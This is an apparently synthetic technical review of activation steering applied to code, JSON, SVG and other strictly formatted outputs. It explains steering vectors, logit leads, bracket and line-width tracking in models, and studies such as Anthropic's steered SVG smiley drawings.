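# Activation steering of code, markup and other outputs with strict syntax

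## What steering is and what it means for output to be valid

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations while it generates text. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built one such vector from the words "Love" and "Hate". When they added it, the model continued the opening "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of the insult it wrote without steering.

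Researchers have since steered sentiment, topic, refusal and truthfulness, mostly in ordinary prose, which people can still read when it is clumsy. But software has to parse program code, JSON records, tool calls (structured requests through which a model operates other software), SVG drawings (pictures written as text) and the strings chemists use for molecules, and one missing character can make the whole output impossible to parse. Steering these outputs means changing their content while keeping them parseable, and studies differ widely in how they check that.

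### How a model arrives at the next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes how the model gives every possible next token a probability, a decoding rule takes the most probable one or draws one at random, and the process repeats until an end marker comes up. Nothing in this process guarantees that generated code obeys the rules of its language. *Generative Compilation* (2026) adds that early mistakes can influence what follows and lead to more mistakes.

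Most of these models are transformers, stacks of layers that process all the tokens so far. For each token, the model carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Attention layers also copy information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones.

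After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

### The steering update

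Steering changes the residual stream at some layer and some token position:

h' = h + αv

The stream before the change is h, the steering vector is v, and the steering strength α sets how much of v is added. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so v stays there unless a later layer cancels it. It can affect the logits directly and through every later layer that takes the altered stream as input.

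Values of α do not carry over from one study to another. Turner and colleagues multiplied a raw difference between two prompts, typically by less than 15. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) varied α between 1 and 4.5 in one test. Jørgensen and Hansen set the activation of a single learned feature to values between 100 and 575. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured strength in multiples of a feature's highest observed activation. They mostly used values between −10 and 10, and found that values around 100 typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

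### Where the vector comes from

The commonest recipe is difference in means. Researchers collect one set of examples that show the property they want and a contrasting set that do not, record the activations on both, and subtract the averages:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

The n₊ examples x⁺ have the property and the n₋ examples x⁻ lack it. Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations over the last few tokens of each prompt before taking the means. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a further step, in which the experimenter picks one vector from the candidates that the formula yields for every layer and token position. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the Python examples are also shorter than the C++ ones, shortness ends up in the vector too.

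The other common source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(h) is how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on any token. People or other models label each feature by the text on which it is most active. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at ten times its maximum activity, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

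To steer with a feature, one can simply set v = dᵢ. Templeton and colleagues instead "clamp" the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value c and leaving everything else alone, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Written out, that comes to

h' = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

so clamping is the same addition with a strength that adjusts to how active the feature already was. A cruder variant puts the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this because it could introduce reconstruction error, and the error need not be small: the SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* guaranteed only 65% of the variance in the activations.

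*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares the two sources. Difference in means starts from a chosen behaviour, while an SAE learns directions from the activations, and someone chooses among them later. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines the two by comparing feature activations on a target corpus and a neutral one, then building v from the few features that differ most. Such a vector should be less entangled with unrelated attributes, which would matter a great deal for syntax, but the paper offers this as a reason for the design, not as a measured result.

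The evidence on which source steers better is mixed. Templeton and colleagues tried difference-in-means vectors in seven cases picked because feature steering had worked. The vectors did about as well in two cases and failed in five, but they were built from only one or two examples of each kind, and Templeton and colleagues say that more data might close the gap. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, found SAEs weaker than simple baselines. When Jørgensen and Hansen reran it with features chosen using labelled data, SAEs came close to a light form of fine-tuning but still did worse than plain prompting, so the choice of feature seems to matter a lot.

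Many of the same studies use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), in *Steering*, review a method by Li and colleagues that probed individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and predicted from some of them with up to 83.3% accuracy whether an output would be truthful. The reviewers ask whether such heads compute truth or detect patterns that go along with it. Probing cannot answer this because it only shows correlation, but adding the direction to the activations and observing the output tests for cause. The probe's weights can also serve as v. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compare this with other ways of constructing v.

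### Which layer and which tokens

Many studies add v at a single layer and choose that layer by trial. For a vector about weddings in the older model GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found an effect from the first layer that peaked at layer 6 and then declined. At the peak, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. Rahman and colleagues tried every layer on half of their prompts and kept the one that produced the target language or library most often. That criterion favours the layer where steering changes the content most, regardless of its effect on syntax.

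The choice of which tokens to steer makes a large difference. Adding v to a prompt token changes the information every later token can get from it through attention. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, in a fixed context, such changes can reproduce the effect of extra prompt text on attention, and that adding the same vector at more positions does not necessarily make the match hold up better when the input changes. Adding v only at generated tokens does not change how the model processes the prompt, but v then acts again each time the model chooses a token, including closing brackets.

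Gao and colleagues recorded the lowest strength at which most outputs started to come out corrupted, for four placements of the same kind of vector:

| Tokens that receive v | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

So a strength that is harmless in one placement can ruin the output in another. The figures for generated tokens probably understate the damage, since outputs stopped at 32 tokens and a program of ordinary length gives the vector many more chances to cause errors. Also, a language model judged whether outputs were corrupted by looking for nonsense, repetition and broken symbols, and a parser might have rejected outputs at lower strengths.

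### Levels of validity

Suppose a model has to extract a name and an age from the sentence "Ada is 36" and return them as JSON, a text format for structured data:

`{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}`

The receiving program has a schema, a description of the keys a record must contain and the type of each value. This one requires a text value under "name" and a number under "age". Small edits to the record fail at different levels:

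| Output | Parses | Fits the schema | Does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}` | yes | yes | yes |
| `{"name": "Ada", "age": 41}` | yes | yes | no |
| `{"name": "Ada", "years": 36}` | yes | no | no |
| `{"name": "Ada, "age": 36}` | no | no | no |

The last record fails because a JSON string must begin and end with quotation marks, as specified in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017). Without the mark after "Ada", the string runs on to the next quotation mark, and the parser cannot parse what follows. The renamed key fails only because the schema lists "age" as required. According to JSON Schema's reference page *object*, keys are optional and extra keys are allowed by default, so a schema that didn't require "age" would accept "years".

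Program code goes through a longer series of checks. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives the usual order of the mechanical checks: split the text into the language's tokens, build a syntax tree from them, then check the tree for faults such as mismatched types. The program must then run without crashing and, finally, do what someone asked for. *NormCode* (2025), which describes a language for writing AI plans, says that in its compiler, "compilation validates structure, not intent". Code is structurally valid if it passes the mechanical checks, and functionally correct if it does the task.

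Successful compilation guarantees less in some languages than in others. A Rust compiler rejects a function call with arguments of the wrong type. Python compiles a file that uses a library without importing it, and fails only when it runs that line. Whether a text parses also depends on the parser. Bray's standard lets JSON parsers accept forms outside the grammar, and *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from TC39, the committee that maintains JavaScript, lets a processor reject grammatical texts on semantic grounds.

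### Content and form

Content is the information, drawing or computation in the output. Form is the set of rules the output must follow for a machine to read it. In Ada's record, the name and the number are content, while the braces, colons, comma and quotation marks are form tokens, which the syntax fully or almost fully determines at their positions. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token the grammar doesn't allow, which protects form and leaves content to the model.

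The line between form and content depends on what is being checked. A JSON parser accepts any string as a key, so the key "age" counts as content when the output is only parsed, but as form when it is checked against the schema. A variable name in a program is a free choice when it first appears, but later uses have to match it. Similarly, importing one plotting library rather than another is a choice of content, but it determines which later function calls are valid. A model steered halfway from one library to the other could write a file that parses but cannot run.

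Indentation is even harder to classify. JSON ignores spaces between elements, but in Python indentation determines which block a line belongs to. Moving a `return` one level deeper, into a loop, can produce a function that still compiles but returns after the first item.

Names that the interpreter treats as interchangeable may also affect a model's predictions. Loftus and colleagues describe a study in which Lucchetti and Guha edited a program without changing its meaning, for example by renaming a variable, until a code model mispredicted a type it had previously got right. The model had evidently been using such names as evidence of the type.

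### Four instruments and their blind spots

The simplest way to check for a steering effect is to look at the output. Templeton and colleagues judged most of their steering effects by reading the outputs, and anyone can see whether a drawing has changed. Inspection can also reveal effects that nobody thought to define in advance. However, a person can inspect only a few samples, tends to pick the striking ones, and misses faults that some viewing software silently repairs.

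A language-model judge scales better. Rahman and colleagues used one to label each output by its language or library, and they acknowledge that this does not fully measure whether the code is correct. AxBench uses a judge to score each output 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept, then takes the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Fluency in AxBench means correct English. Such a judge can give full marks to code with an unclosed bracket because it does not run a parser.

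Parsers and compilers determine exactly whether an output is structurally valid, but they check nothing else. An empty JSON object parses, and so does a program that does nothing. Pass rates also depend on how a study treats outputs cut off by a length limit. *CRoCoDiL* (2026) tested Python from a language model that fills in several tokens at a step. In one setting, 23.7% of the outputs compiled as whole files, and 55.7% compiled after the researchers removed the unfinished end. A steering vector that only makes outputs longer could lower the whole-file rate without making the model worse at syntax.

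Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They come closest to measuring functional correctness, but they cover only the chosen inputs, and code with a security hole can pass every test. A missing bracket and a wrong formula both count as a failed test, so unless a study reports parse errors separately, readers cannot tell from a lower pass rate whether steering damaged the syntax or the logic.

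## Why a steering vector may change content and leave syntax intact

Steered output can still parse even when researchers add the vector at every generated token. The most likely explanation is that models usually predict a closing bracket with much higher confidence than a word, so adding the same vector changes the word but not the bracket. This argument requires only the logits.

### The lead of one token over its rivals

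Let zₜ(α) be the logit of token t after αv has joined the residual stream at some layer. For small α, calculus gives a straight-line approximation:

zₜ(α) ≈ zₜ(0) + α gₜ·v

Here gₜ is the gradient of the logit. It lists how much zₜ would change per unit of change in each entry of the stream, and gₜ·v adds up those changes along the steering vector. Now take the token a with the highest logit and any rival b. Without steering, a leads b by L = z_a(0) − z_b(0). Steering reduces that lead by the shift

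Δ = α (g_b − g_a)·v

Under greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, b overtakes a only when Δ is greater than L. The runner-up has the smallest lead to overcome, so if no rival's shift exceeds a's lead over the runner-up, the token at that position stays the same.

Suppose a model is writing the JSON value `"calm"`. When it chooses the word, the logit for "calm" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "tense", and after the word, the logit for the closing quotation mark is 8 higher than the logit for a comma.

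| Position | Lead without steering | Lead after a shift of 2 | Lead after a shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.5 | −1.5, word changes | −8.5, word changes |
| Closing quotation mark | 8 | 6, mark stays | −1, mark lost |

A shift between 0.5 and 8 changes the word and leaves the record valid. A shift above 8 puts a comma where the closing quotation mark should be, so the string continues past its intended end.

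The shift depends on the direction of v as well as its length. If v is the average difference in activations between two sets of equally valid programs, it is unlikely to favour a comma over a quotation mark, so the shift at form tokens may be small. This reasoning doesn't apply if one set is code and the other is prose.

This example simplifies how real models behave. It gives both positions the same shift, although gₜ changes with the context. It also assumes that the text before the quotation mark stays the same, but changing one word can change which syntax is correct later. The straight-line relationship has some support at the level of whole concepts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a constant shift in log-odds, proportional to the vector's magnitude. In its experiments, the rate at which models behaved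 like a target persona followed the S-shaped curve that such a shift produces.

At high strengths the straight line fails, for a reason that matters for syntax. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits of a transformer as

y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

W is the final matrix, R(α) collects everything that later layers do in response to steering, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales the stream to a standard size. Because of this rescaling, a large αv reduces the contribution of the original h. If αv is twice as long as h and at right angles to it, and later layers do not respond, h contributes about 45% as much to the logits as before. A lead of 8 that h gave one token over another shrinks to about 3.6, before counting any preference that v adds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, the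 logits come to depend only on v and not on the prompt. The model then cannot match a closing bracket to an opening one, so even a vector with no preference among form tokens has a maximum safe strength.

### How sure models are of syntax

The leads of 8 and 0.5 in the example are illustrative. Measurements of real code mostly show the same ordering but are less informative about the size of the gap.

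*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls a position a "lock" when nearly all the probability is on very few tokens and a "fork" when several continuations are plausible. In its example of a sorting program, the choice of algorithm is a fork, and later uses of the variable `mid` are locks. For Verilog, a language for describing circuits, *EARL* (2025) measured entropy, which is how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy was lowest almost exclusively at rigid constructs such as module headers, port lists and white space, and highest at tokens that govern control and timing. The same token, `begin`, could be nearly certain in one place and uncertain in another, so a list of "syntax tokens" would not identify the positions where the next token is nearly certain. *Hot or Cold?* (2023) had earlier found that the tokens hardest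 to predict often come at the start of a code block. Even in reasoning text, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) lists fragments of source code among the most predictable tokens.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) counted a position as a lock if the top token's probability was above 0.65 and as a fork if it was below 0.25. In reasoning text from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, about 78% of positions were locks and 6% were forks. But a top probability of 0.65 guarantees a lead of only about 0.6 logits over the next most likely token, which is close to the content word's lead in the example, so a small shift can still change the top token at a position counted as a lock.

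Testing the argument requires measuring the logit lead at each form token. *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for analysing code models, measures something similar. It computes the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens and maps each token to its place in the syntax tree. But probabilities bunch up near 1, so logit leads of 5 and 8 would give almost the same margin.

Raising the temperature is a rough test of how large the leads are. Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, so T = 2 halves every lead. When Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions to programming problems from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at T = 2, with no rule to discard unlikely tokens, about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. The halved leads were evidently too small to keep the combined probability of tens of thousands of wrong tokens low. With the usual rules for discarding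 unlikely tokens, the same model's rate of correct solutions stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures tested, because usually little more than the top token remained. Steering favours particular tokens and doesn't shrink all leads equally, but the comparison suggests that the harm from a weakened lead depends largely on the sampling rule.

### Small errors add up

A program or a JSON record needs every form token to be right. If each of n form tokens has the same chance ε of going wrong, independently of the others, the share of valid outputs is

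P(valid) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Error chance per form token | 50 form tokens | 200 form tokens | 1,000 form tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |

If outputs have 200 form tokens each, a 0.1% chance of error per token, which no reader would notice in prose, spoils almost a fifth of them, and a 1% chance spoils most of them.

A shift too small to change the most likely token can still make the output invalid if the model samples. If the comma is the only alternative to the quotation mark, a lead of 8 for the quotation mark leaves the comma a probability of about 0.03%, and a shift of 2 towards the comma raises that to about 0.25%. Greedy decoding still picks the quotation mark, but under sampling, with 200 form tokens like it, the share of valid outputs falls from about 94% to 61%. Validity should therefore begin to fall as soon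 as steering is applied, which would fit an experiment on JSON in which validity fell at every strength tried.

Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low. Errors probably cluster, because one mistake leaves the model continuing from unfamiliar text, and clustered errors spoil fewer outputs than the same number spread evenly. But form tokens also vary in their leads, and a few with small leads can cause most of the failures. A steered model that breaks only at deeply nested brackets would look safe on short records and fail on long programs.

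### Syntax that depends on what came before

To close the brackets in `([{}])` correctly, a model has to track how many are open and which kind it opened last. The number of open brackets after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A steering vector is the same at every position, so it cannot supply information that changes from token to token. If it raises the logit of `)`, it does so even where the bracket doesn't belong. Steering therefore seems unable to be a source of correct syntax.

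The steering vector v doesn't have to supply the nesting depth, because the model already tracks depth to write code at all. The vector only must not disrupt that tracking. Whether it can avoid doing so depends on where the model keeps this information and how robust the information is.

#### Closing parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing parentheses. The models' vocabularies include `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))` as single tokens, so the model has to pick the right one in a single step. All seven models were always right when the prompt needed one or two parentheses. Most did poorly on three and four, and the GPT-2 models scored 0% on four.

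The researchers then looked at the attention heads and neurons that write directly to the final logits. A few of these reliably favoured the right token. One head near the end of CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Many others raised the logits of right and wrong tokens together. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama raised both `)))` and `))))`. On this account, errors occur when the many noisy components outweigh the few reliable ones.

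This weakens the assumption that form tokens have large leads. Where three parentheses are needed, the closest rival of `)))` is `))))`, which is a syntax error, and in the failing cases a wrong count was already ahead. When the margin is that small, a small shift could change which token ranks first. A constant vector that favoured `))))` would repair the prompts that need four parentheses but might break those that need three.

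Rai and colleagues didn't use a steering vector because, they said, it was unclear what vector to look for in a task with several answers that depend on position. Instead, they multiplied the output of the reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. A head's output changes with the context, so amplifying it strengthens whichever answer is right at that point. With ten heads amplified, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on three and four parentheses.

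Rai and colleagues also checked the effect on HumanEval, a set of Python problems with unit tests. Amplifying 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9%, Pythia-6.9b's from 10.4% to 11.0% and Llama2-7b's from 11.6% to 17.1%. So an edit to a model's internals can repair one piece of syntax without much harm to the rest. But the choice of component mattered a great deal. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying five more heads that take part in the task at earlier positions cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. They acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit. The models are also small by 2026 standards.

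#### Depth in real code

There is less evidence that models represent depth in ordinary programs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to predict bracket depth in real Python functions from the activations of two small models. The probes were right 86% and 82% of the time even at the input layer, but mainly because most tokens in Python sit at shallow depth, so guessing a low number usually works. Their accuracy at later layers is more informative. It came within a point of its best about halfway through the layers of Pythia-160M, but only 83% of the way through those of Mamba-130M. If larger models differ in the same way, a vector added at a middle layer might arrive after one model has finished computing the bracket depth but before another has. Because probes show only correlation, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) both probed and intervened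 on depth and on the last bracket opened, in small transformers trained only on bracket strings.

#### Counting characters

The best-documented case of such tracking comes from text with a fixed line width, where a model has to count the characters since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a twisting curve. Six dimensions of the residual stream captured 95% of the variation between the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Attention heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and the model breaks the line if the next word won't fit.

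Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace did much harm only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation with the average for another count changed when the model decided to break the line. The information is therefore compact and separable from most of what the model writes, and the reply depends on both properties. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 0.15% of its squared length in a given six-dimensional subspace. Steering vectors are not random, but there is no obvious reason for most of them to align with the directions that represent a character count.

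The tracking can fail even when nothing alters the subspace directly. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters `@@`, which mark positions in listings of code changes, into a prompt. Some of the counting heads then attended to `@@` as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break. Most of 180 other two-character insertions did only moderate harm, and the most harmful were mostly related to code or delimiters. Steering changes what attention heads read from earlier tokens, so it could plausibly misdirect the counting heads in the same way, particularly if the vector relates to code.

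Higher counts also seem easier to disrupt. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) removed character-count directions at one layer of a model and found that line breaks landed further from the right place as lines got wider. At a width of 150, the error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. If bracket depth behaves the same way, steering would do the most damage in deeply nested code. But prose with a misplaced line break is still readable, and neither study ran a parser.

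### What happens as strength rises

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory on eleven language models with concepts such as joy, evil and depression. As the steering strength α rose, most tokens related to the concept became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept rising until they dominated. In their simplified model, tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept appears in the output and the output has not yet collapsed. For some layers and concepts, the dominant token was a punctuation mark, such as a hyphen or a full stop, and the text degenerated, which in code would cause a syntax error almost immediately.

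They also derived how steering at low strength affects cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives the true next token. Near α = 0, the increase is proportional to α², so doubling a small strength quadruples it. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape around zero and levelled off at high strengths. In theory, the increase at each position is half of α² times a variance, which measures how differently v affects the likely next tokens. Where one token has nearly all the probability, the variance is close to zero. If there were two candidates at each position and v affected them with the same difference, the quotation mark in the earlier example would contribute about 700 times less than the word. This supports the idea that weak steering does little to disrupt form tokens, although neither the theory nor the web text covers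 code specifically.

#### Repetition and truncation

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours relevant to alignment, and sorted the failures in free text into repetition collapse and truncation collapse. Either would ruin structured output, because a model that gets stuck repeating itself or stops early never closes its brackets.

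The collapse was abrupt under some conditions, which is consistent with a different token becoming the most likely once the shift exceeds the top token's lead. It also depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector pushed towards or away from it, which agrees with the formula for Δ, where direction matters as well as α. Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the effect on behaviour. This could suit code, since early choices often settle the content and many closing brackets come late, but the experiments did not include code.

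#### Owls and Python questions

The post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) steered Google's Gemma 3 models of several sizes toward a wrong fact and also tested their coding. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon. At each of several increasing strengths, the post measured how often the models' answers contained "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is, and how well the models did on five simple Python questions.

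The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which the answer was wrong but the code was still mostly right. The larger models became incoherent before they answered "owl". Two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, showed a similar trend in the three smaller models, and the range narrowed as model size increased.

The results from the larger models can still fit the argument, even though content did not give way before form, because a well-known fact can also have a large lead. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make "falcon" hard to dislodge. If so, steering a free choice, such as a colour or a library, should be much safer for syntax than steering against something the model knows. But the evidence is slight. The author used one simple method, admits to limited skill with it, and had expected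 it to work better. There were only five questions, so one failure is a fifth of the score, and the score does not separate code that failed to parse from code that gave a wrong result.

#### Auto Steer

A larger test found heavy damage at a single default setting. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) evaluated Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a request such as "be funny" into a set of SAE feature edits. They combined 14 such requests with 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and asked the models to reason in writing before answering. A language-model judge rated coherence from 1 to 5.

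| Model and measure | No steering | Request in the prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% |
| Llama-8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-70B, accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Llama-70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting, scoring 3.3 against 3.0 on the smaller model and 3.6 against 3.1 on the larger. The loss of accuracy varied widely with the request. On Llama-8B, accuracy was 61% when the tool steered towards concise answers and 25% when it steered towards educational ones. Putting the same requests in the prompt caused no such loss overall, so Sprejer and colleagues attribute it to the steering rather than to the behaviours requested.

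These results fit the prediction that damage depends on direction, and they show that a vendor's default strength can already be too high. Because the study tried only one strength, the results don't show whether a safe range exists. They also don't show whether form held up better than content, because the study counted answers without the required answer tag as wrong. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from format errors and some from lost knowledge, in unknown proportions. Separating the two requires a mechanical check of format at more than one strength, as in work on secure code that counted valid outputs at one and two standard units.

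## Drawings and code changed by single features

If form tokens have large leads and content tokens small ones, a suitable steering vector should be able to change what a drawing shows without damaging its markup. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, researchers at Anthropic, published examples of this in *Visual Features Across Modalities* (October 2025). They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a single SAE feature while it wrote a smiley in SVG, and the smile became a frown. They also worked with ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters).

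SVG suits this kind of test because each part of the text corresponds to a visible part of the picture. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) describes SVG as a format based on XML, a markup language of nested tags. Shapes such as circles have their own tags, and a general "path" element gives a starting point and a series of pen movements.

### Features that recognise parts of a drawing

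Tarng and colleagues had Claude generate smileys in both notations and deleted every comment or description that might identify the picture. They then recorded which features were active in a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages. In the SVG version, each eye is an unlabeled small circle.

The feature's activation depended on earlier lines. An `@` on its own did not activate it, but an `@` below the top lines of an ASCII head did. In SVG, one earlier circle for the face was enough. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, even though the whole face was still in the file. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so nothing yet identifies a circle at the top of the file as an eye.

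A drawing of a dog gave similar results in the Sonnet 4.5 base model, the version before training as an assistant. The features for eyes, mouth and nose were active on both the dog and the ASCII face. After the researchers moved the mouth's curves away from the eyes, though, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar instead. In another dog, drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code, and no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. These features evidently reflect what the preceding code makes likely, so the same steering vector might have a different effect on a file whose elements are in a different order.

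Tarng and colleagues leave open whether the model plans a picture before drawing it. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) studies this question in models trained only on text and code. Probes found a coarse layout in the activations before generation began, but it reflected only what the prompt implied. While drawing, the models tracked the shapes they had produced so far instead of following a fixed plan. If Claude works the same way, a vector added at every generated token could alter the picture at many points.

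### Steering a smiley

The prompt for the steering test contained the code for a smiley and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. The code had a yellow circle for the face, two black circles for the eyes and a path for the mouth, with no labels. Without steering, the Sonnet 4.5 base model copied the face closely but put the smile a little lower. To find features to steer with, the researchers checked which ones were active on plain sentences about concepts such as smiles, eyes and cats.

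In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, steering negatively on a feature labelled "say smile" produced a frown in both SVG and ASCII. Halfway between the smile and the frown, the model drew a straight mouth. Steering positively on "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and "say wrinkles" added wrinkles. The new drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the example. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, describes further variants, including a pink unicorn with a yellow triangle for a horn, an orange lion, and a single large eye in place of the face.

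#### Changing one number

The mouth in the prompt is this path:

`<path d="M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60" ... />`

`M 30 60` puts the pen at the left end of the mouth, 30 units across and 60 down. `Q` draws a curve to the last point, 70 across and 60 down, and bends it towards the control point in between, 50 across and 80 down. SVG measures height downwards from the top edge. If c is the height of the control point, the curve's height after a fraction t of its width is

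y(t) = 60 + 2t(1 − t)(c − 60)

At both ends the second term is zero, so the corners of the mouth stay at 60 whatever c is. In the middle, where t = ½, the height is 60 + (c − 60)/2.

| Path data | Height of the middle | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60` | 70, below the corners | smile |
| `M 30 60 Q 50 60 70 60` | 60, level with them | straight line |
| `M 30 60 Q 50 40 70 60` | 50, above them | frown |

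The last two rows illustrate the geometry and are not recorded model output. All three paths have the same commands and the same number of values. According to *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization* (2026), the SVG standard fixes how many values each command takes, which is four for `Q`. The standard does not restrict what those values are, so even a control point at 4,000 would parse, though most of the mouth would be off the page. Steering therefore needs to change only one value, and the straight mouth at intermediate strength is consistent with that value changing gradually.

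However, the vector can't simply make small numbers more likely throughout the code, because that would also move the eyes and shrink the face. The steered drawings were still recognisable faces, so later layers must have given the same added vector different effects at different places in the code. Tarng and colleagues did not investigate how this happened.

#### Adding an element

Ears demand more. After the mouth, the unsteered model can finish with the closing tag `</svg>`. To draw an ear it has to open a new element instead, for example (again as an illustration):

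`<polygon points="15,25 20,2 40,12" fill="gray"/>`

Closing the file and opening an element are both valid at that point, so the first step is still a choice of content. But the model, still under steering, must then give the new element a legal name, attributes, equals signs, paired quotation marks and a closing slash. A cat with two ears, six whiskers and a muzzle could take nine new elements. If each has a dozen form tokens, and each token has a 0.1% chance of error, the additions alone would break about 10% of the cat drawings. Turning the smile into a frown adds no form tokens, so success with frowns is weak evidence of success with cats.

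The prompt probably made both tasks easier because it contained a complete, valid drawing for the model to copy. The form tokens should therefore have larger leads over other tokens than if the model had drawn from scratch.

People who judge the results by eye can also miss syntax errors. If the mouth's path loses its last number, for example, the file is still valid XML, and under the SVG standard, software should draw a faulty path only up to the command with the error. The mouth would vanish, and a viewer might take the blank expression for an effect of steering.

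### Promoting a word and detecting it

The "say" in "say smile" marks a motor feature, Tarng and colleagues' term for a feature whose strongest effect on the logits is to promote words for a concept. A perceptual feature is active when the concept appears in the input. Motor features steered the drawings more effectively than perceptual features, but the researchers give no figures for the difference.

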